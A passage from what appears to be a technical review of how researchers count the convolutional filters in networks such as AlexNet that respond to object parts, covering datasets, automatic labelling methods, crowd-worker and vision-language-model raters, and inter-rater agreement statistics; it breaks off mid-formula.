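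People who build part datasets have to stop somewhere, and they say openly how they do it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, labelled parts in 100 photographs for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They looked up each object in Wikidata, a public database of facts, which divides a hammer into handle, striker and hammerhead. Where Wikidata had no clear answer, they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. They then applied some rules:

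- The parts should add up to the whole object.
- An object should have roughly three to eight parts. To reach three, they split the stick of a maraca into a joint and a handle. A flatworm counts as a single part.
- If two parts overlap a lot, only the larger gets a label. An acoustic guitar therefore has a fingerboard but no strings.

These rules are sensible for a project that took 50 annotators about 8,000 hours, but they are unrelated to what filters respond to. A filter for guitar strings would be missed, like the filter for door handles.

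Blume, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PARTONOMY*, tried to get more specialised parts, such as the spraying rig of an agricultural aeroplane. They had a language model propose visible parts for each object, and then removed unsuitable suggestions by hand. Their comparison of datasets shows how much the size of a list depends on how one counts. The last column divides the number of object–part pairs by the number of classes:

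| Dataset | Object classes | Distinct part names | Object–part pairs | Pairs per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 | 30 | 193 | 9.7 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 818 | 3,308 | 3.3 |
| PARTONOMY-Core | 534 | 862 | 1,976 | 3.7 |

PASCAL-Part has 30 parts if "leg" counts as one part, and 193 if a horse's leg and a cow's leg count separately, as do left and right. The newer datasets cover many more objects but divide each one into fewer parts. Even after merging left and right, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had 6.6 parts per class, about twice as many as the newer datasets have. The newer datasets are much better for studying a network that classifies 1,000 kinds of object, but they may cover parts such as the handles and spokes of a familiar object no better than PASCAL-Part does.

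Blume and colleagues had the same problem when they tested models that answer questions about images. A model might output "clip" where the dataset has "clamp", or correctly name a part that nobody had labelled. They switched to multiple-choice questions to avoid marking such answers wrong.

When annotators can type any name, the parts they can name are limited by their vocabulary instead of by the dataset. One of the names in the AlexNet experiment was "finish", the glass trade's term for the top of a bottle's neck, where the cap goes. Most people would have written "rim" or "top", or perhaps decided that the region had no name and chosen "something else". Another name, "tube", could mean a bicycle's inner tube or a tube in its frame. A different pair of annotators would have produced a somewhat different list, and possibly a different count of part filters.

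### Scoring every unit against 1,197 concepts

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, avoids differences between annotators by leaving the naming to a fixed procedure. It compares the regions of a unit's top 0.5% of activations with the labels for all 1,197 concepts in Broden, which include scenes, objects, materials, textures and colours as well as parts. If $M_k$ is the region that unit $k$ marks in an image, and $L_c$ is the region that people have labelled with concept $c$, the score adds up areas over all images:

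$$
\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}
$$

The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. The IoU sums include only images with at least one label of the same type as the concept, so a part's IoU is calculated only on images that have part labels.

The pass mark of 0.04 looks very low, but the fixed 0.5% makes it demanding for some concepts. Suppose a concept covers a share $q$ of the total area. Even if the unit's region lies entirely inside the concept's region, or the other way round, the IoU is only the smaller area divided by the larger. If the unit also marks about 0.5% of the images that enter the sum, it can pass only when

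$$
\frac{\min(0.005,\,q)}{\max(0.005,\,q)} > 0.04,\qquad\text{that is, when } 0.0002 < q < 0.125.
$$

A part that takes up 1% of a photograph and appears in one photograph out of 100 covers 0.01% of the dataset's total image area. No unit could score above 0.02 for that part, however reliably it responded. A unit that detects door handles might well be missed for this reason, even if Broden had a label for them.

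Bau and colleagues warn that units whose concepts are missing from Broden score badly. Such a unit can also score just high enough to get the wrong label. If the hub takes up 5% of a bicycle wheel, a filter that highlights exactly the hubs has an IoU of 0.05 with "wheel" and counts as a wheel detector.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* includes examples of units that people and the procedure named differently. For one unit in a network trained on scenes, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the procedure chose "crosswalk". For another, people wrote "windows" and the procedure chose the texture "chequered". None of these names is clearly wrong. The procedure picks the label with the best overlap, while a person picks the word that comes to mind.

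### Attempts to widen the vocabulary

A segmentation model, which is a network that assigns a label to every pixel, can outline more parts without further hand annotation. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used such a model to score units against 1,825 concepts, of which 1,452 were parts. They created 1,340 of these parts automatically by dividing the boxes around objects in 335 classes into top, bottom, left and right halves. The remaining parts, about 112, had ordinary names, compared with 234 parts in Broden. An advantage of the halves is that a unit can match a region that has no name, such as the lower half of a chair.

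The segmentation model was also not very accurate on parts. Its regions had an average IoU of 28.8% with those people drew, so a unit could fail to match a part because the model had missed it. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, trained here to recognise scenes, the 512 units matched 22 parts and 51 kinds of object. Several units can match the same part, so this count of parts does not give the share of units that respond to parts.

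Concept induction takes its vocabulary from an encyclopaedia. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected the images on which its activation reached at least 80% of its maximum (the positive set) and those on which it stayed at or below 20% (the negative set). A program then searched a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for a description that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. It scored each description by

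$$
\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{positive images that fit}+\text{negative images that do not fit}}{\text{all images in the two sets}}.
$$

With 40 positive and 60 negative images, a description that fits 38 of the positives and 3 of the negatives has a coverage of (38 + 57) / 100 = 0.95.

To check the names, Sen Sarma and colleagues searched for each one on Google Images and ran the results through the network. They confirmed a name if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. They confirmed names for 32 of 64 neurons, compared with 19 in an earlier study that used the same method. The two studies used different networks and image collections, so the increase does not show that a richer vocabulary explains more neurons.

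The result also provides little evidence about filters and parts. The 64 neurons were in a dense layer, where each neuron produces one value for the whole image, so there is no activation map to show which part of an object matters. Almost all the confirmed names were objects or scenes, and six neurons were just named "snowy mountain". Even with the encyclopaedia, the program still needed labels, because it could use only objects that people had annotated in the images and that had an exact match in the hierarchy.

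The most flexible option so far is open-vocabulary segmentation, in which the user types a list of words and a model marks the matching regions, including for words it wasn't trained on. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used this to describe units by combinations of up to three concepts, such as "cat and white, or dog". On a dataset with human labels, descriptions based on the model's regions overlapped with the units about as well as descriptions based on the human ones. But for the units' highest activations, the two sets of descriptions shared only 56% of their labels, in some cases because one had "CD player" and the other "video player".

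One unit in La Rosa and Gilpin's scene network appeared to respond to shop windows, for which the dataset had no label. Both versions of the procedure described the unit with related words such as "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words to the list, the new description included them and overlapped more with the unit's response. A wrong suggestion would have done little harm, since the procedure keeps a concept only if it improves the overlap. But a person first had to look at the images and notice what the unit responded to, as the AlexNet annotators did for every filter.

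Segmentation models also have more trouble with parts than with whole objects, and the usual open-vocabulary tests for parts are narrower than their name suggests. *Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2025) uses a version of PASCAL-Part with 116 categories, 74 for training and 42 treated as "novel". The novel categories are still on PASCAL-Part's list, so a good score on them does not show that a model can find parts missing from the list, such as door handles.

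None of these newer works repeats the count of filters that respond to parts. La Rosa and Gilpin come closest. They probed a bird-species network with a list that included birds' parts, and showed that one unit responded to particular parts as well as to certain species and colours, but they don't report what share of the layer's units respond to parts. Li and colleagues, and Blume and colleagues, built their datasets to train and test recognition models. PartImageNet++ would suit a new count in AlexNet, since its photographs come from the ImageNet training set. Under its rule on overlapping parts, though, a car's door would probably be labelled but not its handle.

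## Crowd workers and vision-language models who name the shared concept

The two AlexNet experts who named what filters respond to needed an estimated 19 hours each for a single layer. Crowd workers are cheaper, more numerous and mostly unaware of what the researchers hope to find, but they are paid by the task, so some will answer without looking closely. Experiments with crowd workers therefore need a way to catch careless answers. They should also let workers report that a unit's images have nothing in common, which not all of them do. Some researchers instead use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

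### Sixty images and six kinds of concept

Zhou and colleagues recruited their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They studied two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the 60 images with the strongest responses and cut away everything except the region that the unit responded to. A worker then had three tasks:

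1. Write down the theme of the 60 images, in any words. The examples included "car", "blue" and "vertical lines".
2. Mark the images that do not fit the theme.
3. Assign the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

To catch careless workers, the researchers planted three images with strongly negative scores for the unit. A worker could not submit the form without marking all three as misfits. This stops people who accept every image without looking, but it offers less protection against a vague theme. For example, "things found indoors" might exclude the three planted images and still fit all the others.

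The researchers defined a unit's precision as the share of images that the worker left unmarked:

$$
\text{precision}=\frac{\text{images that fit the theme}}{\text{all images shown for the unit}}
$$

They counted a unit as having a clear concept if its precision was above 75%, or more than 45 of the 60 images. About 60% of the units in each layer passed. The AlexNet experts had recognised something in only about 20% of filters, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the two studies counted.

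Workers gave every unit a theme, so only low precision reveals a unit without a consistent one. This makes the result sensitive to the worker's choice of words. In an invented example, a unit's 60 images show 24 wheels, 18 car windows and 18 stretches of road. If the worker writes "wheel", they mark 36 misfits, and the unit fails with 40% precision. "Parts of a car" gives 70%, which still fails. "Things you see on a street" gives 100%, so the unit passes, but it no longer counts as a part detector.

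The 60 images were a mix of all kinds of photographs, so a filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws would probably have failed the 75% test. The experts, however, counted it as a part filter in three classes.

Workers identified more units for objects and whole scenes in the scene-trained network, although it had not been given object labels. They identified more units for object parts, simple elements and colours in the ImageNet-trained network. A count of part filters from one network would therefore not apply to the other, even though they have the same architecture.

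### A second vote on each description

The descriptions from this experiment later served as the human baseline for Network Dissection, the automatic method that matches units to labelled concepts. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, three raters wrote a short phrase for each unit and stated how confident they were. The researchers kept the most common phrase if the raters agreed, and the most confident one if they did not. They then asked new raters whether this phrase was valid, and counted the unit as interpretable if it was.

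In the fifth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, 194 of 256 units (76%) passed. The second vote is a useful safeguard against workers who invent a theme for a meaningless set of images, because someone else has to accept the theme. It can also reject a unit unfairly, because a unit with a clumsy phrase failed even if a better phrase existed.

For each of the 194 units that passed, raters then judged both the human phrase and the label from Network Dissection. They saw 15 images with highlighted patches and voted on whether the name described most of the patches. The researchers shuffled the names and did not reveal which ones came from people.

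| Kind of unit | Units in the fifth layer | "Yes" votes for the human phrase | "Yes" votes for the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

Only 16 of the layer's 256 units, or 6%, were part units. This is close to the experts' 7%, but theirs is an average over object classes in a network trained to find objects, so the match doesn't confirm either figure.

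The comparison is biased towards the human phrases. The table includes only units whose human phrase raters had already accepted once, so those phrases were likely to score well in the second round. It leaves out the other 62 units, including any that the automatic label would have described better. The true gap between people and Network Dissection is therefore probably smaller than 20 percentage points. For part units, the 13-point gap amounts to about two units out of 16, too few to conclude much from.

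Accepting a name is also easier than thinking of one. A rater who would not have thought of "crosswalk" may well agree that it describes a set of striped patches. If the percentages are shares of units, raters accepted both names for at least 62% of the 194 units, since 91% and 71% must overlap by at least that much. Some of these pairs were presumably the same name or nearly so, but other units had two different names that raters accepted, so a "yes" vote does not show that a name is the best description of what the unit responds to.

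### Panels of a hundred synthetic images

A pool of photographs may contain few examples of whatever a unit responds to. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, by Gale, Martin and colleagues, avoids this problem by using synthetic images. For each unit in AlexNet, the researchers adjusted the input to an image generator over 200 steps to increase the unit's response to the resulting picture. The procedure also rewarded pictures that looked realistic and differed from one another. The researchers made 100 pictures per unit and arranged them in a 10 × 10 panel.

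Paid participants looked at each panel and decided whether the pictures had an object, an animal or a place in common. Only concrete things counted, so in the training examples the correct answer was "no" when the pictures shared just a colour, a shape or a texture. Participants who answered "yes" then typed a simple name for what the pictures shared, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish".

The experiment divided 3,299 panels into 64 lists, with five or six participants per list. Each list had four panels from the fifth layer, 32 from the first fully connected layer, and 15 or 16 from the output layer, where each unit stands for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

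| Layer | Units shown | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First fully connected | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% |

In the fifth layer, 11 units (4.3%) reached the 80% level, which required "yes" answers from at least four of the five participants. If the "yes" answers had been scattered at random over the fifth-layer panels, only about two units would have reached it, so chance alone does not explain the 11. For units that reached this level, participants also mostly gave the same name, with an overlap of 89.5% after the researchers grouped answers such as "beer", "glass" and "drink".

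The output layer can be used to check the method because each unit's class is known. When at least 80% of participants saw a common object, their name for it matched the unit's class 95.4% of the time, so a clear "yes" is trustworthy. A "no" is much less so, since about four in ten output units failed to reach 80% even though each stands for a class that people can name. The synthetic pictures must sometimes have been too strange, or the classes too obscure. If fifth-layer panels failed equally often, the true share would be about 7% rather than 4.3%, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

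The panels are also a poor way to count part filters, because the question mentioned objects, animals and places but not parts. A participant who saw a hundred dog muzzles could reasonably answer "dog", and one who saw a hundred sets of spokes might answer "no". The 4.3% is best read as a cautious estimate of the share of filters whose synthetic images people recognise as a concrete thing. Such filters are not necessarily reliable detectors, since Gale and colleagues also found that AlexNet's most selective units missed many photographs of their object or responded to many photographs of other things.

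### Descriptions that always name something

Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected the largest set of human descriptions for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They had Mechanical Turk workers describe about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three workers per unit. Four of the networks were versions of AlexNet and ResNet152 that classify objects or scenes. Two were versions of BigGAN, which generates images, and one was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another.

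Each worker saw a unit's top 15 images, with the regions of strongest activation highlighted, and wrote one sentence. This took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents. At that speed, the roughly 61,000 descriptions took more than 500 hours. To qualify, Hernandez and colleagues required workers to have at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%, and to choose the best description for two units from another network.

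The paper describes the task as finding what the highlighted regions have in common, but the form asked workers to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" and told them that the regions might show several different things. For a filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws, "wheels, legs and paws" is therefore a complete and correct answer. For 15 unrelated regions, a worker can list whatever is there. The task has no answer that means "these images share no concept", so every unit gets a description and the share of described units is 100% by design.

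To estimate filter coverage from these descriptions, someone would have to read them and decide which ones name a single concept. The published examples suggest that this would be difficult:

| Unit | Three workers' descriptions |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth layer | "the legs of animals"; "legs of birds and animals"; "upper portion of animal legs" |
| AlexNet, third layer | "whiskers of animals and flowers"; "items with many thin lines in a row"; "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" |
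| ResNet152, a late layer | "chains, poles and animals"; "long, thin objects"; "brown snakes" |

The fourth-layer filter is a very clear example of a part filter. For the third-layer filter, one worker listed two unrelated things and another described a single pattern that covers both, so whether the filter counts as polysemantic depends on which description one uses. The ResNet152 unit is even less clear, because its three descriptions are a list, a shape and a kind of animal.

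Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement between workers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. The average scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks, with 0.25 for the AlexNet trained on ImageNet. These scores are hard to interpret as agreement about a concept, because a low score can mean that two workers saw different things or that they described the same thing at different levels of generality. For example, "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" could both be accurate, but they have little wording in common.

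The descriptions were not meant for counting. Hernandez and colleagues used them to train a program called MILAN, which writes descriptions for new units. For a set of image regions $E$, it looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$
\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),\qquad \lambda=0.2.
$$

The first term is high if a person would be likely to write $d$ about these regions. The second lowers the score of phrases that people write about many different units. Suppose that "objects" has a probability of 0.02 both for these regions and in general, while "dog noses" has a probability of 0.01 for these regions and 0.0001 in general. With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −3.13 and "dog noses" scores −2.76, so MILAN picks "dog noses", even though a person is more likely to write "objects" about these regions.

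In tests on networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet had a BERTScore of 0.38 against the human descriptions, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection's labels. MILAN's score is also higher than the workers' agreement with one another (0.25), but this does not mean that it describes networks better than people do, because short, common phrases may be easier to match. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600.

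MILAN's descriptions also tend to leave out part of a mixture. For a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, the description omitted the cupcakes. Where a person wrote "green animals and plants", MILAN generated "grass", and where a person wrote "fruit, insects, food", it generated "food". These are only a few examples, but such errors would be serious in a count of filters because they make a polysemantic unit look as if it responds to only one concept.

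### GPT-5.4 as the only rater

Vision-language models can answer the same yes-or-no question as a person, and they need no training on human descriptions of units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines whether neurons that recur in independently trained networks become more selective as the networks grow. It covers both language and vision transformers, and uses answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to measure selectivity in the vision models. A neuron in these vision models has one value for each patch of the image, so its values form a grid much like a filter's activation map.

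For each neuron, the researchers ranked 50,000 generated images and showed GPT-5.4 the top 20, each with a map of where the neuron responded. The model answered whether a single visual feature explained all 20 images, then described the feature or gave a reason for answering no. The share of "yes" answers rose with network size for the recurring neurons and fell for the others.

A "yes" here covers much more than semantic parts, because the prompt allows textures, colours and patterns that are hard to name, as long as they are consistent. The filter for the area between a dog's eyes and its nose would count, although the AlexNet experts filed it under "something else". The ranking also works against small parts, because Dravid and colleagues ranked images by the neuron's average activation over the whole image rather than its peak. An image with one strongly highlighted door handle could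 therefore rank below an image with weak activation everywhere.

The share of "yes" answers also depends on how many images GPT-5.4 sees. It fell as the researchers increased the number from 2 to 50, and started to level off at about 20. The drop makes sense, since it is easy to find something that two images have in common.

To validate GPT-5.4 as a rater, Dravid and colleagues tested whether it could predict a neuron's behaviour. After the 20 images, it saw ten new ones without activation maps: the neuron's next five strongest images, and five random ones from the weaker half of the pool. It had to pick those that would activate the neuron. Over five rounds of 100 neurons each, the results were:

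| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all ten images judged correctly) | 79.2% | 50% |
| Precision (share of its picks that were right) | 86.5% | 50% |
| Recall (share of the activating images that it picked) | 69.8% | about 50% |

In a typical set of ten, GPT-5.4 picked about four images and was right about three or four of them. It clearly gets real information about the neurons from their top images. The test is fairly easy, though, because it contrasts some of the strongest images in the pool with images from the weaker half and includes none in between.

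More importantly, the test does not check the yes-or-no answers the researchers used to calculate their shares. For a neuron that responds to wheels, legs and paws, GPT-5.4 could notice all three and pick the right images every time, whether or not it had said the neuron responds to a single concept. No person judged the same neurons either, so the validation cannot show whether people would have given the same answers.

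Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that these verdicts depend on the level of detail. A unit that responds to cats and dogs has one concept if "mammal" is an acceptable answer, and two if the answer has to be a species. They therefore use the verdicts only to compare groups of neurons. This is reasonable because a rater that is too generous with all neurons can still rank two groups correctly. But an estimate of how many filters respond to parts requires an accurate count.

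### Four people and two models on the same images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people and models rated the same material. A different team ran the 60-image experiment. The pilot covered 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer of DINOv3, a recent vision model. It compared three ways of generating images that activate a feature. MACO adjusts pixels directly, DiffExplainer adjusts the text prompt of an image generator, and EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, steers the generator towards images that activate the feature more strongly.

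Four people, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite each looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. They described the shared concept and rated its clarity from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear). The scale lets a rater report that there is no concept, which Hernandez and colleagues' form did not. The average ratings were:

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
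|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All four people and both models put EnergyDPS first among the three methods. For every method, both models' averages were within the range of the human averages.

The people's ratings differed greatly, however. Person 3 gave almost every MACO set the lowest possible rating, while Person 1 rated MACO nearly as highly as EnergyDPS. When human ratings are this far apart, a model's ratings can easily fall between them. The paper's summary gives human averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but weighting the four people equally gives 2.02 and 1.79, which reverses the order. Perhaps the four did not all rate the same number of sets.

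People and models can give similar average ratings and still disagree about individual features. Suppose a person rates 50 of 100 features 4 and the rest 1, and a model does the opposite. Both average 2.5, but they disagree about every feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also measured how much the written descriptions varied, but they pooled all six raters, so their measure cannot separate agreement among people from agreement between people and models. To replace people in a count of part filters, a model would have to agree with them filter by filter.

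### Sixteen people and two neurons

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared people with a model on individual images, but for only two neurons in a sparse autoencoder trained on photographs of birds. One neuron responded to branches and the other to water.

Their automatic rater never sees a photograph. It works on captions:

1. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image.
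2. The language model Gemma reads the captions for five of the neuron's top images, together with the neuron's activation in each square, and writes down the concept.
3. Gemma then reads captions for ten other images, five with high activations and five random ones, and predicts the activation in each square.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

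To check that the captions carried useful information, the researchers shuffled them between squares in a separate test. The average score over 100 neurons fell from 0.35 to about zero.

The human participants did the same tasks with the photographs themselves, and rated each square as low, medium or high. Even with only two neurons, this took them 25 minutes on average. On the same three-step scale, Gemma scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, compared with human averages of 0.51 and 0.63. Most participants identified both concepts correctly, so their lower scores came mainly from the tedium of predicting 16 values per image. The study gives no evidence that Gemma is better than people at naming the concept, the task that matters for counting filters.

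Chiaburu and colleagues also tested whether the images that were hard for people were hard for Gemma. The scores of people and Gemma had a correlation of 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from very weak to very strong, and the researchers call their estimate imprecise. The difference between the two neurons may explain some of the correlation, since water was easier than branches for both people and Gemma.

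The correlations leave out six further images in which the neuron did not respond at all, because a correlation cannot be calculated for them. Gemma correctly predicted no response for four of the six, and seven of the 16 participants were right about more than four. Images without the concept are important for judging a rater because they show whether the rater sees a concept that isn't there.

The choice of participants and neurons also made agreement more likely. The researchers cut the participants from 21 to 16 by excluding people whose explanations for both neurons were missing or very unspecific, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". This is a sensible way to remove people who did not try, but "I don't know" is a legitimate answer when counting filters, and the experts found no concept for most AlexNet filters. The two neurons' concepts, branches and water, are easy, and neither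 is a part of the birds in the photographs.

None of these three studies tested a model on the AlexNet experts' question of whether a filter responds systematically to a part that people can name. Such a test could show the same panels of ten shaded photographs to several people and a model, and compare their answers for each filter. It would need many panels on which people say "no", including some made of randomly chosen photographs. It would also need panels for parts that datasets leave out, such as door handles, because a model that recognises wheels and heads but overlooks handles would repeat the error that human raters were supposed to correct.

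## How agreement, thresholds and denominators change the fraction

Whether a model could replace human raters depends partly on how well people agree with one another. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured agreement between their two AlexNet annotators on two of the 16 object classes, one from each annotator's half. Both annotators answered all 512 questions about these classes, and they chose the same one of the five answers 79% of the time.

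### Chance agreement and kappa

Two people who usually answer "no" will often agree even if neither of them looks at the photographs. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this. It compares the raw agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ one would expect from two raters who answer independently, but use each answer as often as the real raters did:

$$
\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}
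$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The paper does not give the answer shares for the two shared classes, so one can only illustrate the calculation. Suppose both annotators followed the averages over all 16 classes, which were 7% "semantic part", 3% "background", 10% "something else", 78% "no" and 2% "not sure". Then

$$
P_e = 0.07^2+0.03^2+0.10^2+0.78^2+0.02^2\approx 0.625,\qquad
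\kappa\approx\frac{0.79-0.625}{1-0.625}\approx 0.44.
$$

"No" answers contribute 0.61 of the 0.625 chance agreement. A kappa of 0.44 counts as "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, which many researchers use to describe kappa values in words.

Kappa is very sensitive to the assumed share of "no" answers. If that share was 68% in the two shared classes, and the other answers grew in proportion, kappa would be 0.58. If it was 88%, kappa would be only 0.05. The limited number of questions also adds some uncertainty. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing where raters disagree. If the 512 questions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for raw agreement is roughly 75% to 83%. With chance agreement fixed at 0.625, kappa would be between about 0.35 and 0.53.

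### Agreement on the answer that matters

Even an exact kappa would combine all five answers, whereas the estimate that 7% of filters respond to parts depends only on the "semantic part" answer. At the average rate, each of the two annotators would have chosen that answer for about 36 of the 512 shared questions. Their raw agreement of 79% means they answered about 108 questions differently. They could have chosen "semantic part" for the same 36 filters and disagreed only about other answers, or they could have chosen it for two entirely different sets of 36, which would account for 72 of the 108 disagreements.

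A statistic called specific agreement can tell these cases apart. If both raters chose a given answer $a$ times, and only the first or only the second chose it $b$ and $c$ times, the specific agreement on that answer is

$$
\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}.
$$

Positive agreement estimates the probability that a second rater would call a filter a part filter if the first rater did. If the annotators agreed on 18 part filters and each named 18 others, positive agreement would be 36/72, or 50%. If their answers had been statistically independent, it would be about 7%.

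de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend this measure for medical diagnoses. They constructed two sets of ratings to match published results on 46 pairs of X-ray images, in which two rheumatologists judged whether joint damage had progressed:

| | Images in date order | Images in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw progression | 33 | 13 |
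| Both saw no progression | 5 | 25 |
| Disagreed | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 83% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Specific agreement on "progression" | 89% | 76% |
| Specific agreement on "no progression" | 56% | 86% |

With the images in date order, raw agreement was 83%. That figure doesn't reflect the lower agreement on the rare answer, "no progression", which a colleague would have confirmed only a little more than half the time.

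Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' paper does not report agreement separately for each answer, so readers cannot tell how often a second expert would have confirmed a part filter. Fourteen of the 16 classes had no second expert. The 79% agreement also covers only the type of answer, so if one annotator typed "leg" and the other "hoof", they still agreed that the filter responded to a semantic part.

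Raters often agree least on rare answers. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four language models, rather than people, sorted Bengali social media posts into categories. They agreed most on common fallback labels, and their agreement on rare categories was close to random. All four agreed in 45% of cases for the category "Other", but never for "Economy". In the AlexNet experiment, the natural fallback was "no".

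### Objections to kappa

Many researchers dislike kappa because it can be low when raw agreement is high. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) gives an example in which two people agree on 80% of cases and kappa is 0.375. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990. It arises when one answer is much more common than the others, because the agreement expected by chance is then high and leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

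*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme example. Two raters judge 125 people. They both answer "positive" for 118 and disagree about the other seven. The raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this contrary to intuition.

Whether a value near zero is wrong depends on what the ratings are for. Whenever one rater said "negative", the other said "positive", so the ratings are useless for finding negative cases, and a value near zero describes them fairly. Someone counting part filters is in the same position, because they are also looking for a rare answer.

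Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, based on the idea that raters guess only in some cases and are certain in the rest. For two possible answers, with $\pi$ the average share of "positive" ratings, the estimate is

$$
P_e = 2\pi(1-\pi).
$$

AC1's estimate of chance agreement is at most 0.5 and becomes small when one answer dominates, so AC1 stays high where kappa drops. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same ratings. On Landis and Koch's scale, that kappa indicates "moderate" agreement and that AC1 "substantial" agreement.

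Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, is the probability that two independent raters disagree if both give positive ratings at the same rate. In their example, two raters each answer "positive" 90% of the time. They must agree in at least 80% of cases, because their negative answers can cover at most 20%. At this minimum, they never agree on a negative case, and kappa is −0.11 while AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also reject the use of Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, since the scale was made for kappa.

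The AlexNet figures show the same problem. With the average answer shares, the five-answer version of AC1 is about 0.77, much higher than the kappa of 0.44. But two annotators who answered at random with the same shares, without looking at the photographs, would have an AC1 of about 0.59. AC1 also fits this task poorly because it assumes that an uncertain rater is equally likely to choose any answer, whereas an annotator who sees nothing consistent in ten photographs is supposed to answer "no".

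Researchers still handle the problem in opposite ways. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which analyses social media comments about harm from AI, treats its low kappas as an effect of one answer dominating, and relies on raw agreement and AC1. Kappa was exactly zero for some tasks because one annotator gave the same answer every time. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), on failures in AI product recommendations, reports raw agreement of 95.1%, with 93.0% expected by chance, and calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 the more honest figure. The second approach suits rare answers better, because an annotator who always gives the same answer may well be right most of the time without having shown any ability to tell cases apart.

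*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes a defence of kappa by Kraemer and colleagues, who argue that high reliability is very hard to achieve by any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. This applies to looking for part filters among 256 mostly unnameable filters. The paper also advises calculating kappa for each category, because a good overall value can hide a poor value for one category. Publishing the full 5 × 5 table of the two annotators' answers in the AlexNet experiment would have let anyone calculate kappa, AC1 and the specific agreement on "semantic part".

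### Passing seven out of ten

Suppose the region that a filter highlights shows a certain part with probability $p$ in each of its top images, independently of the other images. The probability that at least seven of the ten images show the part is

$$
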